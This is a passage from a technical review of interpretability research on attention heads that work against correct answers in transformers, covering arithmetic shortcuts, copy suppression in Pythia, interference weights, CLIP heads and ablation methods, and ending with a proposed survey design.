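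Each input is equally likely to end up in any of the heads, independently of the other inputs. The theorem covers the case where the head that holds U holds neither V nor W, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But a gain on task A doesn't require that head to lack W. If the head also holds W, removing it still reduces the risk on task A to 0, because W never appears there, and raises the risk on task B to 4 + c². A removal that helps A and harms B therefore exists whenever different heads hold U and V, which has a probability of 2/3.

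Several assumptions limit the result. The researchers supply the three input directions instead of letting the model learn them, and they restrict the heads' matrices so that the inputs can't interact. The weights start small, and every training step uses the exact average loss, without noise.

The ban on interactions matters most, because it creates the conflict. W is 0 only in task A, so the input identifies the task. A model that could multiply U by W² would give U no weight in task A and full weight in task B, and would make no errors in either. Real prompts usually identify the task too, and an MLP can combine inputs in this way, so a lasting conflict in a language model would need another cause, such as too little capacity to handle every case separately.

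Six heads in Pythia-410M opposed correct labels but supported correct antonyms, which is consistent with such a compromise. An easy first test for the three-billion-parameter models would be to run the version altered for arithmetic on the other three benchmarks.

### Skills that interfere during training

A model can also learn two useful procedures that interfere with each other on a single task. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) observed this in 10.6-million-parameter transformers (six layers with six heads each) trained from scratch on arithmetic.

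One task was to compare two four-digit numbers and answer ">", "<" or "=". To test each digit separately, the researchers used pairs that differ in only one place, such as 5293 and 7293. The model began to compare the thousands digits early, but at about step 200 its errors on pairs like this one rose again as it learned to answer "=". This was probably because 5293 and 7293 match in three of four places, so they resemble a pair of equal numbers. With more training, the model learned to do both.

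The interference lasted longer in a sorting task, where the model had to order four numbers of three or four digits each. It learned at roughly the same time to rank the numbers by each of their digits, instead of learning to use later digits only to break ties. It then sometimes mixed up the digits of two numbers. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, it might output 6582 and 6689.

The researchers compared inputs where two digit positions give the same order with inputs where they conflict. In 6582 and 6689, the hundreds and the units both put the first number first. In 6589 and 6682, the hundreds put the first number first, but the units put it second. Over the last ten checkpoints, the model mixed up digits in 3.61% of the agreeing cases and 6.63% of the conflicting ones.

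These models seem to learn skills in an order that depends on which patterns in the data are easiest to find. When adding four numbers, the models learned the thousands digit of the sum first and the units last or nearly last, the reverse of the method taught in school. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the leading digit of each number gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum, but no single digit gives any information about the rest of the sum without the carries. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the model also failed to learn the lower digits.

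Zhao and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so they can't say whether particular heads cause the sorting errors. Larger models, with up to 100 million parameters, still learned addition from the highest digit down, but that doesn't show whether they would also mix up digits when sorting.

### A shortcut with nothing underneath

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) got a model to learn either a sound procedure or a shortcut by changing only the order of the equations in the training problems. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of up to five additions and subtractions modulo 23. The model had to give the final value without writing any steps.

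When every chain listed its equations in the order needed to solve them, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps. It scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones, although its training included no chains that long. Activation patching showed that it calculated each intermediate value and passed it to the next step. When the researchers stopped each token from attending beyond its own equation, accuracy collapsed, but it recovered quickly once tokens could attend to the previous equation.

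A second model, trained on the same equations in shuffled order, seems to have learned to combine the numbers without calculating the intermediate values. Two invented problems show when this approach works.

| Problem | Right answer | Numbers strung together |
|---|---|---|
| a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b | 9 | 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 |
| a = 6 + 2, b = 10 − a, c = 4 + b | 6 | 6 + 2 + 10 + 4 = 22 |

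The shortcut fails in the second problem because subtracting the variable *a* reverses the signs of the numbers that make it up. On five-step problems listed in order, the second model's accuracy was 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did, and 3% to 5% when two or more did. The first model's accuracy hardly depended on the number of subtracted variables.

Random guessing among 23 answers would be right 4.3% of the time, so the second model does no better than chance on the hardest problems. These results give no evidence that the shortcut overrides a correct calculation, so removing the heads responsible for the shortcut would probably not improve the answers.

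Larger models show a similar pattern. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from nearly 100% to about 30% on three-step problems when both later equations subtracted a variable and it had to answer without writing out its steps.

### Copying a name before suppressing it

Competing heads appear during ordinary pre-training in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. *Copying Before Suppression* tracks the 160-million, 410-million and one-billion-parameter versions as they learn to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Early in training, all three favor the repeated name, "John". At step 2,000, the smallest model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, well below chance, but it later recovered.

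The model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, but such sentences contribute very little to that loss. When the model did worst on them, it gave both names low probabilities, averaging 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the correct one. Copying names that have just appeared probably helps with much other text.

To find the cause, the researchers looked for heads whose replacement improved the answer, then tested those heads on new names and sentences. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference for the correct name by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest. On the main set of sentences, the three models' average logit differences at their worst points were −0.75, −0.70 and −0.54. The copying heads could therefore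 account for all of the wrong preference in the smallest model, but only part of it in the others.

A further test showed that the heads copy names. The researchers swapped only the information the heads read from the first "John" for information from the other name. The heads' output then shifted towards that other name.

The models recover as another head learns to lower the repeated name's score. In the smallest model this is head 8.9, which does almost nothing at step 2,000.

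| Head 8.9 in Pythia-160M | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the second "John" | 0.9% | 84.9% | 93.4% |
| Direct contribution to the score of "John" | −0.03 | −1.34 | −6.22 |

The researchers took this head's parameters from the end of training and put them into the model from step 2,000, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. In the two larger models, the same operation raised it to 89.3% and 81.0%. Across the three models, the transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap in logit difference between the worst point and the end of training, so other changes must also contribute.

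On this account, the copying heads compete with the right answer because the computation that should counter them has not formed yet, and the recovery doesn't require those heads to change. The same information can even go from harmful to useful during training. When the researchers replaced the vector at the second "John" with a random one of the same length, the logit difference rose by 0.92 at step 2,000 but fell by 4.13 at the end of training, when the suppressing head relies on that position.

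The dip recurred in nine more 160-million-parameter Pythia runs with different random seeds, starting weights or data orders. All nine fell below chance, to an average low of 27.7%. In OLMo-1B, a model from another family, disrupting the second mention also helps early in training and hurts at the end, though the researchers didn't trace the heads responsible.

The reason copying comes first is unclear. Suppression may be useless until something promotes the repeated name, which would also fit the behavior of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which suppresses a word only when earlier layers predict it. The order could also depend on the training data. Testing these explanations would require changing the data or interfering with copying during training.

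### Harm from packing too much into one vector

Some harmful connections don't help with any task. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer at Anthropic. It has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions.

There are 4,096 × 4,096 direct connections from input tokens to output tokens, or about 16.8 million, but the two matrices that produce them contain only 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each connection separately, and adjusting the useful ones also changes others. An interference weight is one of these connections that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

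Turner and colleagues give the example of "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model can complete by predicting "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

To measure such connections throughout the model, the researchers split the MLP into 4,096 learned features and calculated every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million connections. They scored each in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the connection is removed, so a harmful one has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the connection changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a connection that adds w to the logit of one token whenever a given input token is present, its effectiveness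 on that input is

½ · w² · p(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the output token. If w is 2, the result is 0.32 for a token with a probability of 20%, but only 0.0002 for one with a probability of 0.01%. The connection to "utions" is large but has little effect because other parts of the model make that token very unlikely. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective connections from "IN".

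Most harmful connections do little damage. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half lowered the loss on average and about 40% raised it, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In total, the helpful connections lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. Deleting the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by only 0.01. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have reduced the interference further.

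Given these figures, interference alone is unlikely to make a whole head harmful on ordinary text, since a head contains many connections and the helpful ones dominate. A few harmful connections could still matter on a narrow task that happens to rely on the inputs they affect. Removing a compromise like the one in the three-head model improves one task but worsens another, whereas removing an interfering connection, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", would not have this drawback. A head that contained both kinds of connection would be hard to classify by ablation.

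### Addition models that agree on an algorithm

In small models, training can also converge reliably on a procedure that is only almost correct. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model that adds numbers correctly unless a carry passes through several digits. For 555 + 446, it gives 901 instead of 1,001. A second model, trained with a different random seed and optimisation method, learned essentially the same algorithm and failed in the same way.

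In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez removed this flaw by using more layers and adding difficult cases to the training data. They trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of up to 15 digits. Most of the models had two or three layers, with three or four heads per layer. Twenty-nine of the models each made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions.

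The accurate models have to write the leading digit first, before any of the others, so they need to know at once whether a carry will reach it. They classify each pair of digits by its sum:

- 8 or less: no carry
- 10 or more: carry
- 9: uncertain, because it depends on the next pair to the right

For 555 + 448, the digit sums from left to right are 9, 9 and 13. A sum of 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. Here the 13 produces a carry that passes through both 9s, so the answer is 1,003 and begins with 1.

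An automated search found the same set of steps, in a valid order, in all 27 accurate models that had learned addition or both operations. The models differed in which head carried out each step and how many heads duplicated it. In one five-digit model, the researchers kept only the 48 components the search had marked as useful and replaced the other 104 with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead.

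The agreement applies to models that met the accuracy target. Twelve of the 39 models trained on addition or on both operations missed it, as did five of the seven trained only on subtraction.

### What separates the two outcomes

Lin and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest comparison, because its two models had the same design and the same equations. Both were trained on many problems where stringing numbers together gives the wrong answer, so penalizing a shortcut isn't enough to prevent it. The shuffled problems also made the right procedure harder to learn, since the model first had to find the equation that defined each variable.

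The addition models also needed suitable data and a design capable of the right procedure. Long carries are rare in random questions, with the longest occurring about three times in 10,000 for ten-digit numbers, so getting them wrong adds little to the average loss. Quirke and colleagues generated 60% of their training questions to include such difficult cases. But in early experiments, extra examples of long carries sped up training without reducing the final loss. Adding heads to a single layer didn't reduce it either, and two layers with two heads each weren't enough. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each.

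Sharing heads between tasks doesn't have to cause a conflict. One model trained on both addition and subtraction started from a finished addition model. Of the 48 components copied from that model, the new one used 42 for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for those with a negative answer. Many of these components calculate the possible answer digits for several operations at once, and the last layer selects the right digit based on the operator and the sign of the answer. The three-head model in the theorem can't select this way, so its output has to be a compromise.

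Training puts less pressure on a general language model to correct any one fault. The addition models were trained on a single kind of problem until their loss was close to zero, whereas Pythia's errors on repeated names contributed very little to its loss. General models also must fit far more tasks and associations into a limited space. These conditions should make competing heads more likely to remain after training, but no study here varied them separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

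The accurate addition models may also contain competing heads that the tests couldn't detect. These models make fewer than ten errors in a million, so removing a head could hardly improve their accuracy, and Quirke and colleagues looked for components whose removal causes errors, not ones whose removal corrects them. The 17 less accurate models would be a better place to search because they make more errors that could be corrected, the right algorithm is known, and the researchers have released the trained models. If removing a head from one of them corrected errors on long carries, researchers would still need to explain why training had not eliminated that head's harmful effect.

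## How common competing heads are and whether findings transfer

The accurate addition models all used the same algorithm but implemented its steps in different heads, so whether a finding about one model transfers to another depends on whether it concerns the algorithm or the heads. Researchers also say a result "transfers" when it carries over to another task or to new data. The table treats transfer across models, tasks and data as separate questions, and adds a fourth about whether removing the heads does damage elsewhere.

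| Question | What stays the same | What changes | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same kind of competition occur in other models? | the task | the model | repeat the search in each model, then test what the heads attend to and write |
| Do the same heads matter for other tasks? | the model and the heads | the task | remove the heads and look for an effect in either direction on the other task |
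| Does a chosen set still help on new data? | the model, the heads and the task | the questions | freeze the set and test it on new questions, first from the same source and then from others |
| Does removing the set damage other abilities? | the altered model | everything else the model can do | compare the altered and intact models on many tasks and on ordinary text |

Zhou and colleagues found that late heads push against the right answer to negated questions in all six models they tested, but no single list of heads would work for every model. The twelve gains that Nguyen, Bair and Kolter measured show that a frozen set of heads can help on new questions from the same source, but not whether the arithmetic set would help or harm performance on programming.

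### Remembered facts and false statements

A prompt can contradict a fact the model has learned. In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick studied this with questions about capital cities, and found heads in Pythia-1.4B that supported either the remembered answer or the one in the prompt. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues did similar work on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B with a wider range of facts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* re-examined both studies in 2025, using Ortu and colleagues' prompts. One of these prompts contains the false statement that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete.

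Each model has its own 10,000 prompts, all about facts that it completes correctly without the false statement. With the false statement, GPT-2 gave the fact only 412 times. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 contribute most to the false answer. The heads that contribute most to the fact are 10.7 and 11.10, the same two that work against the right answer in the sentence about Mary and John.

The researchers multiplied the attention that these two heads give to the false word.

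| Attention multiplied by | 0 | 1 (intact) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts given, out of 10,000 | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

At 100 times the normal attention, the model mostly gave neither answer. Multiplying the attention of random heads in the same layers by up to ten made little difference.

The two heads also oppose true statements, as expected from copy suppression. When the researchers put the true answer in the prompt, strengthening the heads lowered GPT-2's accuracy to below 90% at five times the normal attention and below 70% at ten times. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening the heads that promote facts also lowered accuracy to below 70% at ten times.

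Suppressing the false word doesn't necessarily make the model recall the fact. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject of the sentence contains the answer, as "the Bank of England" contains "England". With ten times the normal attention, GPT-2 gave the fact for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. Many of the correct answers may therefore be copied from the subject rather than recalled.

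The effect carried over to new wording, though its size varied. Strengthening the same two heads produced more facts in all nine combinations of sentence structures the researchers tried. The best result for each combination ranged from 33% to 77%.

The findings carried over less well to new topics. Yu and colleagues had found that the heads they chose using capital cities didn't generalise well to a broader set of facts. In Pythia-6.9B, heads 18.10 and 24.5 favour the fact for some kinds of answer and the false statement for others. Their contributions average almost exactly zero over the whole dataset, so a search that averages over all topics would miss both. In GPT-2, the most influential heads varied in strength across topics, but each favoured the same side throughout. Larger models may have more specialised heads, but comparing two models from different families can't establish that.

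### Rewriting a sentence with the opposite sentiment

A similar competition occurs when a model has to change a word from its prompt. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, gave models prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". The answer should be a word like "bad", but some heads copy "good".

In GPT-2, heads 10.1 and 10.4 do the most to preserve the original word. Head 7.5 supports the change by attending to the label "Negative", which receives 57% of its attention in this example. Similar opposing groups appear in Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B. In those models, attention heads seem to contribute more to changing the word, while GPT-2 relies more on its MLPs.

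A head's attention pattern doesn't show which side it supports. Heads 9.7 and 10.1 both pass information from "good" to the end of the prompt, but 9.7 raises the score of "bad" relative to "good" and 10.1 lowers it.

Adding "not" to the end of the prompt makes "good" the right answer, and head 10.1 then helps. Part of this reversal comes from the scoring, which is "bad" minus "good" for the first prompt and "good" minus "bad" for the second. A head that adds 1 to "good" both times scores −1 and then +1, so it can count as competing on one prompt and useful on another without doing anything differently.

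The study's most practical result came from amplifying a helpful head, 7.5. The researchers asked GPT-2 to rewrite whole sentences from movie reviews and used a classifier to check whether the sentiment had changed. Amplifying the head raised the success rate from under 50% to over 90%, with little change in how closely the new sentences matched the originals. They couldn't also counteract head 10.1 on this task, because that requires knowing which word carries the sentiment. On the short prompts, where they could change both heads, doing so worked no better than amplifying 7.5 alone.

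### Image search

Competing heads also appear in models that process images. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful heads in the image encoders of CLIP models, which match pictures with captions. Each encoder represents a picture as a sequence of image tokens plus a "class token" for the whole picture.

The researchers weakened heads instead of removing them. They divided a head's attention to the image tokens by ten, then rescaled all its attention weights to add up to 1. A head that gave 20% of its attention to the class token and 80% to the image tokens would then give 71% to the class token and 29% to the image tokens.

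The researchers first weakened each of the 144 heads in a Chinese-language CLIP model, one at a time. They measured mean recall, the average of how often the right picture appears in the top 1, top 5 and top 10 results. Weakening head 11.6 produced the largest gain, raising mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because they measured it on the same 1,000 image-caption pairs they used to compare the heads. When they weakened every head that had produced a gain on its own, mean recall rose by 2.6 points on those pairs but by only 1.5 on a separate test set.

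The researchers then used better search methods, which typically weakened 30% to 40% of the heads. The next table shows the results of choosing heads for the smallest English-language model using 1,000 pairs from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Test images | Measure | Intact | Heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO, new photographs | mean recall | 58.9% | 61.5% |
| Flickr30k, another photograph collection | mean recall | 83.0% | 84.9% |
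| ReCoS, natural images | right picture first | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| ReCoS, images of code, calculations and text | right picture first | 17.1% | 14.6% |

The chosen set helped on new photographs, including those from other collections, but hurt on images unlike the ones used to choose it. Nearly all of the drop in the last row comes from pictures of code, where the score fell from 27.7% to 20.3%.

Changing a third of the heads at once also reveals little about any one of them. Some changes may help only in combination, and others may have almost no effect. The search is closer to light training on 1,000 examples than to a count of harmful heads.

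### Competition without one responsible head

In some models, many heads contribute to a shortcut and none has a large effect. Khan, P and Shaik (November 2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, describe such a case in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between labelled options. Each option has a name and a description, such as "billing" followed by a sentence about payments. The model reads a text, then scores each option at a marker token placed before that option.

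The researchers made the two cues conflict by moving each name to another option's description. The description should determine the answer, but a model they had fine-tuned followed the name on 58.8% of 951 questions. It did so on 66.9% of the 320-question sample they used for their interventions.

Each of the 448 heads was removed in turn by mean ablation. Removing the head with the largest effect lowered the rate at which the model followed the name by 8.8 percentage points, or 7 of the 80 questions used for ranking. The ten strongest heads accounted for 29% of the total effect, well short of the prediction, made before the experiment, that they would account for at least half.

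The next table compares removing the highest-ranked heads with blocking only the connection through which each marker reads its own option's name. The shortcut rates come from the 160 questions in two subject areas that the researchers didn't use to rank the heads.

| Intervention | Follows the name | Accuracy with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top head removed | 70.6% | 90.3% |
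| Top 10 removed | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 20 removed | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Top 40 removed | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 removed | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| 80 random heads removed | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| Markers can't read their own names in layers 14 to 17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

Removing 80 heads weakened the shortcut but also cut ordinary accuracy by more than half, so the shortcut rate may have fallen partly because the model was performing worse in general. Blocking attention from the markers to the names worked better and barely reduced accuracy. This affects all 64 heads in the four layers but leaves everything else they do intact. A search that only removes whole heads would have missed this intervention, which was the most effective one.

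The targeted block also lowers accuracy when the names are the only information about the options. After the researchers deleted all the descriptions, the fine-tuned model answered 83.8% of the questions correctly without the block, but only 61.5% with it.

Khan and colleagues also trained a version on examples with misleading or meaningless names, and it followed the name on only 11.2% of the sample. When they stopped the markers from reading the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate rose to 55.9%. The model was still reading the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. Counting wrong answers would therefore underestimate how often this kind of competition occurs.

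These results come from one architecture and from questions written by a language model. They show that a strong shortcut can exist without a strong shortcut head, but not how often this happens.

### One comparison task in six models

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models use similar heads for the same task. Each of the six models they tested answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" correctly at least 98% of the time. They then took pairs of questions with the two numbers swapped and patched each head's output from the "Yes" question into the "No" question. As before, a score of 1 means full restoration.

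| Model | Highest-scoring head | Score | Second-highest score | Third-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The researchers conclude that a few heads produce the comparison signal in the Qwen models, while many heads share the work in Llama and Gemma. The scores support the conclusion about Gemma, where no head stands out, but not the one about Llama, whose top head scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B's and leads the second-highest head by a wider margin.

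The evidence about Llama comes mainly from the layer where the signal appears. In the Qwen models, a two-dimensional projection of the residual stream separated the "Yes" questions from the "No" questions only after the layer with the top head. In Llama, the two groups were already separate by layer 13, two layers before the top head. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before its top head. However, a two-dimensional projection can miss information. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching the path from head 20.12 to the two main heads affects the answer, so useful information must exist before layer 24.

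These heads support the right answer, but the same differences could affect a search for competing heads. If two models had equally strong shortcuts, removing one head might fix many errors in a model that concentrates the shortcut in a few heads, but almost none in a model that spreads it across many.

Head numbers don't help match heads across models. Head 24.5 is important for comparing numbers in Qwen2.5-3B, and Pythia-6.9B also has a head 24.5 among its topic-dependent heads, but this is a coincidence because a head's number only gives its position in the model. Researchers have to match heads by what the heads read and write and what happens when they are removed.

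Head numbers are more useful when the models descend from the same trained weights. Khan and colleagues compared the effects of removing each head across related versions of Laya. The effects in their main fine-tuned version correlated at 0.51 with those in the original model and 0.65 with those in another fine-tuned version. The correlation with the version trained on changed names was only 0.04, partly because that version had little shortcut behaviour left to measure.

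### Stable algorithms with changing components

Components can also change within one model family while the algorithm they carry out stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that found this pattern in several circuits, including the one for the name task. The study followed Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training.

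Even when models use the same algorithm, its competition with other mechanisms can have different results. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied an added wrong number much less often than smaller models from the same families.

Even within one finished model, a search can return different circuits for the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed this with a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word and ten more words, then the first five again, and should produce the target. They made four versions of the task, each using words of a different frequency, and a control version that mixed the frequencies. They ran an automated search three times on each of the five versions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

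The circuits differed between the versions in structure but not in function, which the researchers call "phantom specialization". In Pythia-410M, for example, the circuits for the rarest words kept 4.9% of the model's connections, compared with 4.1% for the most common ones. The model still seems to copy rare and common words in the same way. Circuits found with one group of words also worked on the others, and the connections that most versions had in common recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activations between the versions confirmed that the model represented the words interchangeably for this purpose.

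Redundancy explains how this can happen. Suppose two connections, A and B, carry the same information and the model needs only one. On one set of prompts, deleting A changes the output by slightly less than the search's threshold, so the search deletes A and must then keep B. On another set, deleting A changes the output by slightly more than the threshold, so the search keeps A and can delete B. The two circuits contain different connections, even though the model does the same thing on both sets. Repeated searches on words of the same frequency also produced different circuits, as expected if redundancy is the cause.

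The experiment used one simple task and one family of models, so it doesn't show that every difference between circuits is an illusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues that found systematically different circuits for different wordings of the name task, and found that the same head could carry different signals depending on the wording. Comparing which heads appear in two circuits is therefore not enough to prove whether they use the same mechanism.

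A cross-test can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a search for competing heads picks three heads using one group of arithmetic questions and three different heads using another group. The experimenter can remove each set in turn and test the model on fresh questions of both kinds. If removing either set helps on both kinds, and removing all six heads adds little, the two sets probably disrupt the same process. If removing each set helps only on the kind of question used to pick it, the mechanisms may really differ. If removing either set doesn't help on any fresh questions, the original gains were probably luck. This test would be a useful addition to the gate-fitting study by Nam and colleagues, where repeated runs marked very different heads as interfering.

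### What a survey would need to measure

None of these studies shows how common competing heads are. The researchers usually chose tasks where they expected a conflict, or created one by adding a false statement or swapping names. They then searched many heads and reported the most effective ones. Studies that found no competing heads may also be less likely to be published.

A base rate also needs to specify whether it counts models or heads. The helpful sets that Nguyen, Bair and Kolter found contained at most three heads, less than half a percent of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B. Competing heads could therefore exist in nearly every model and still make up a very small share of all heads.

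A survey could estimate how common competing heads are and how often findings about them transfer. It would start from a fixed list of models of different families and sizes, and select tasks at random from a large pool instead of choosing those with known errors. It would exclude tasks on which a model's score has no room to rise, and report every remaining result, including failures to find anything.

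Researchers could estimate the share of heads that compete by removing 100 randomly chosen heads from each of 20 models, one at a time, and testing each altered model on the same 20 tasks. With 2,000 questions per task, this would take about 80 million answers. If removing a head flips 5% of the answers at random, the standard error of the measured gain in accuracy is 0.5 percentage points, as in the earlier calculation. About 2.3 in every 100 heads whose removal gives no real gain would then pass a 1-point cutoff by chance. Retesting the heads that pass on another 2,000 questions would reduce this to about 0.05 in every 100.

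If 5% of heads were competing on a given task, an estimate of that share from a sample of 2,000 heads would have a standard error of about half a percentage point. The estimate would still miss heads whose removal improves performance by less than the cutoff, and heads whose removal helps only when they are removed together. A separate two-stage search on some of the same models and tasks would show how often removing a small set of heads helps.

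The survey's result would depend on how broad the tasks are, since almost any head in the late layers can look like a competing head on a narrow enough task. The survey should therefore report separate rates for narrow tasks, broad benchmarks and ordinary text.

Testing every head on every task would also show whether the heads that hurt one task matter for others, and how much performance would drop if they were removed. For example, removing a head might raise arithmetic accuracy by 2 points but lower accuracy on several other tasks. In current studies that test only the task used to choose the head, that removal would look like a success.
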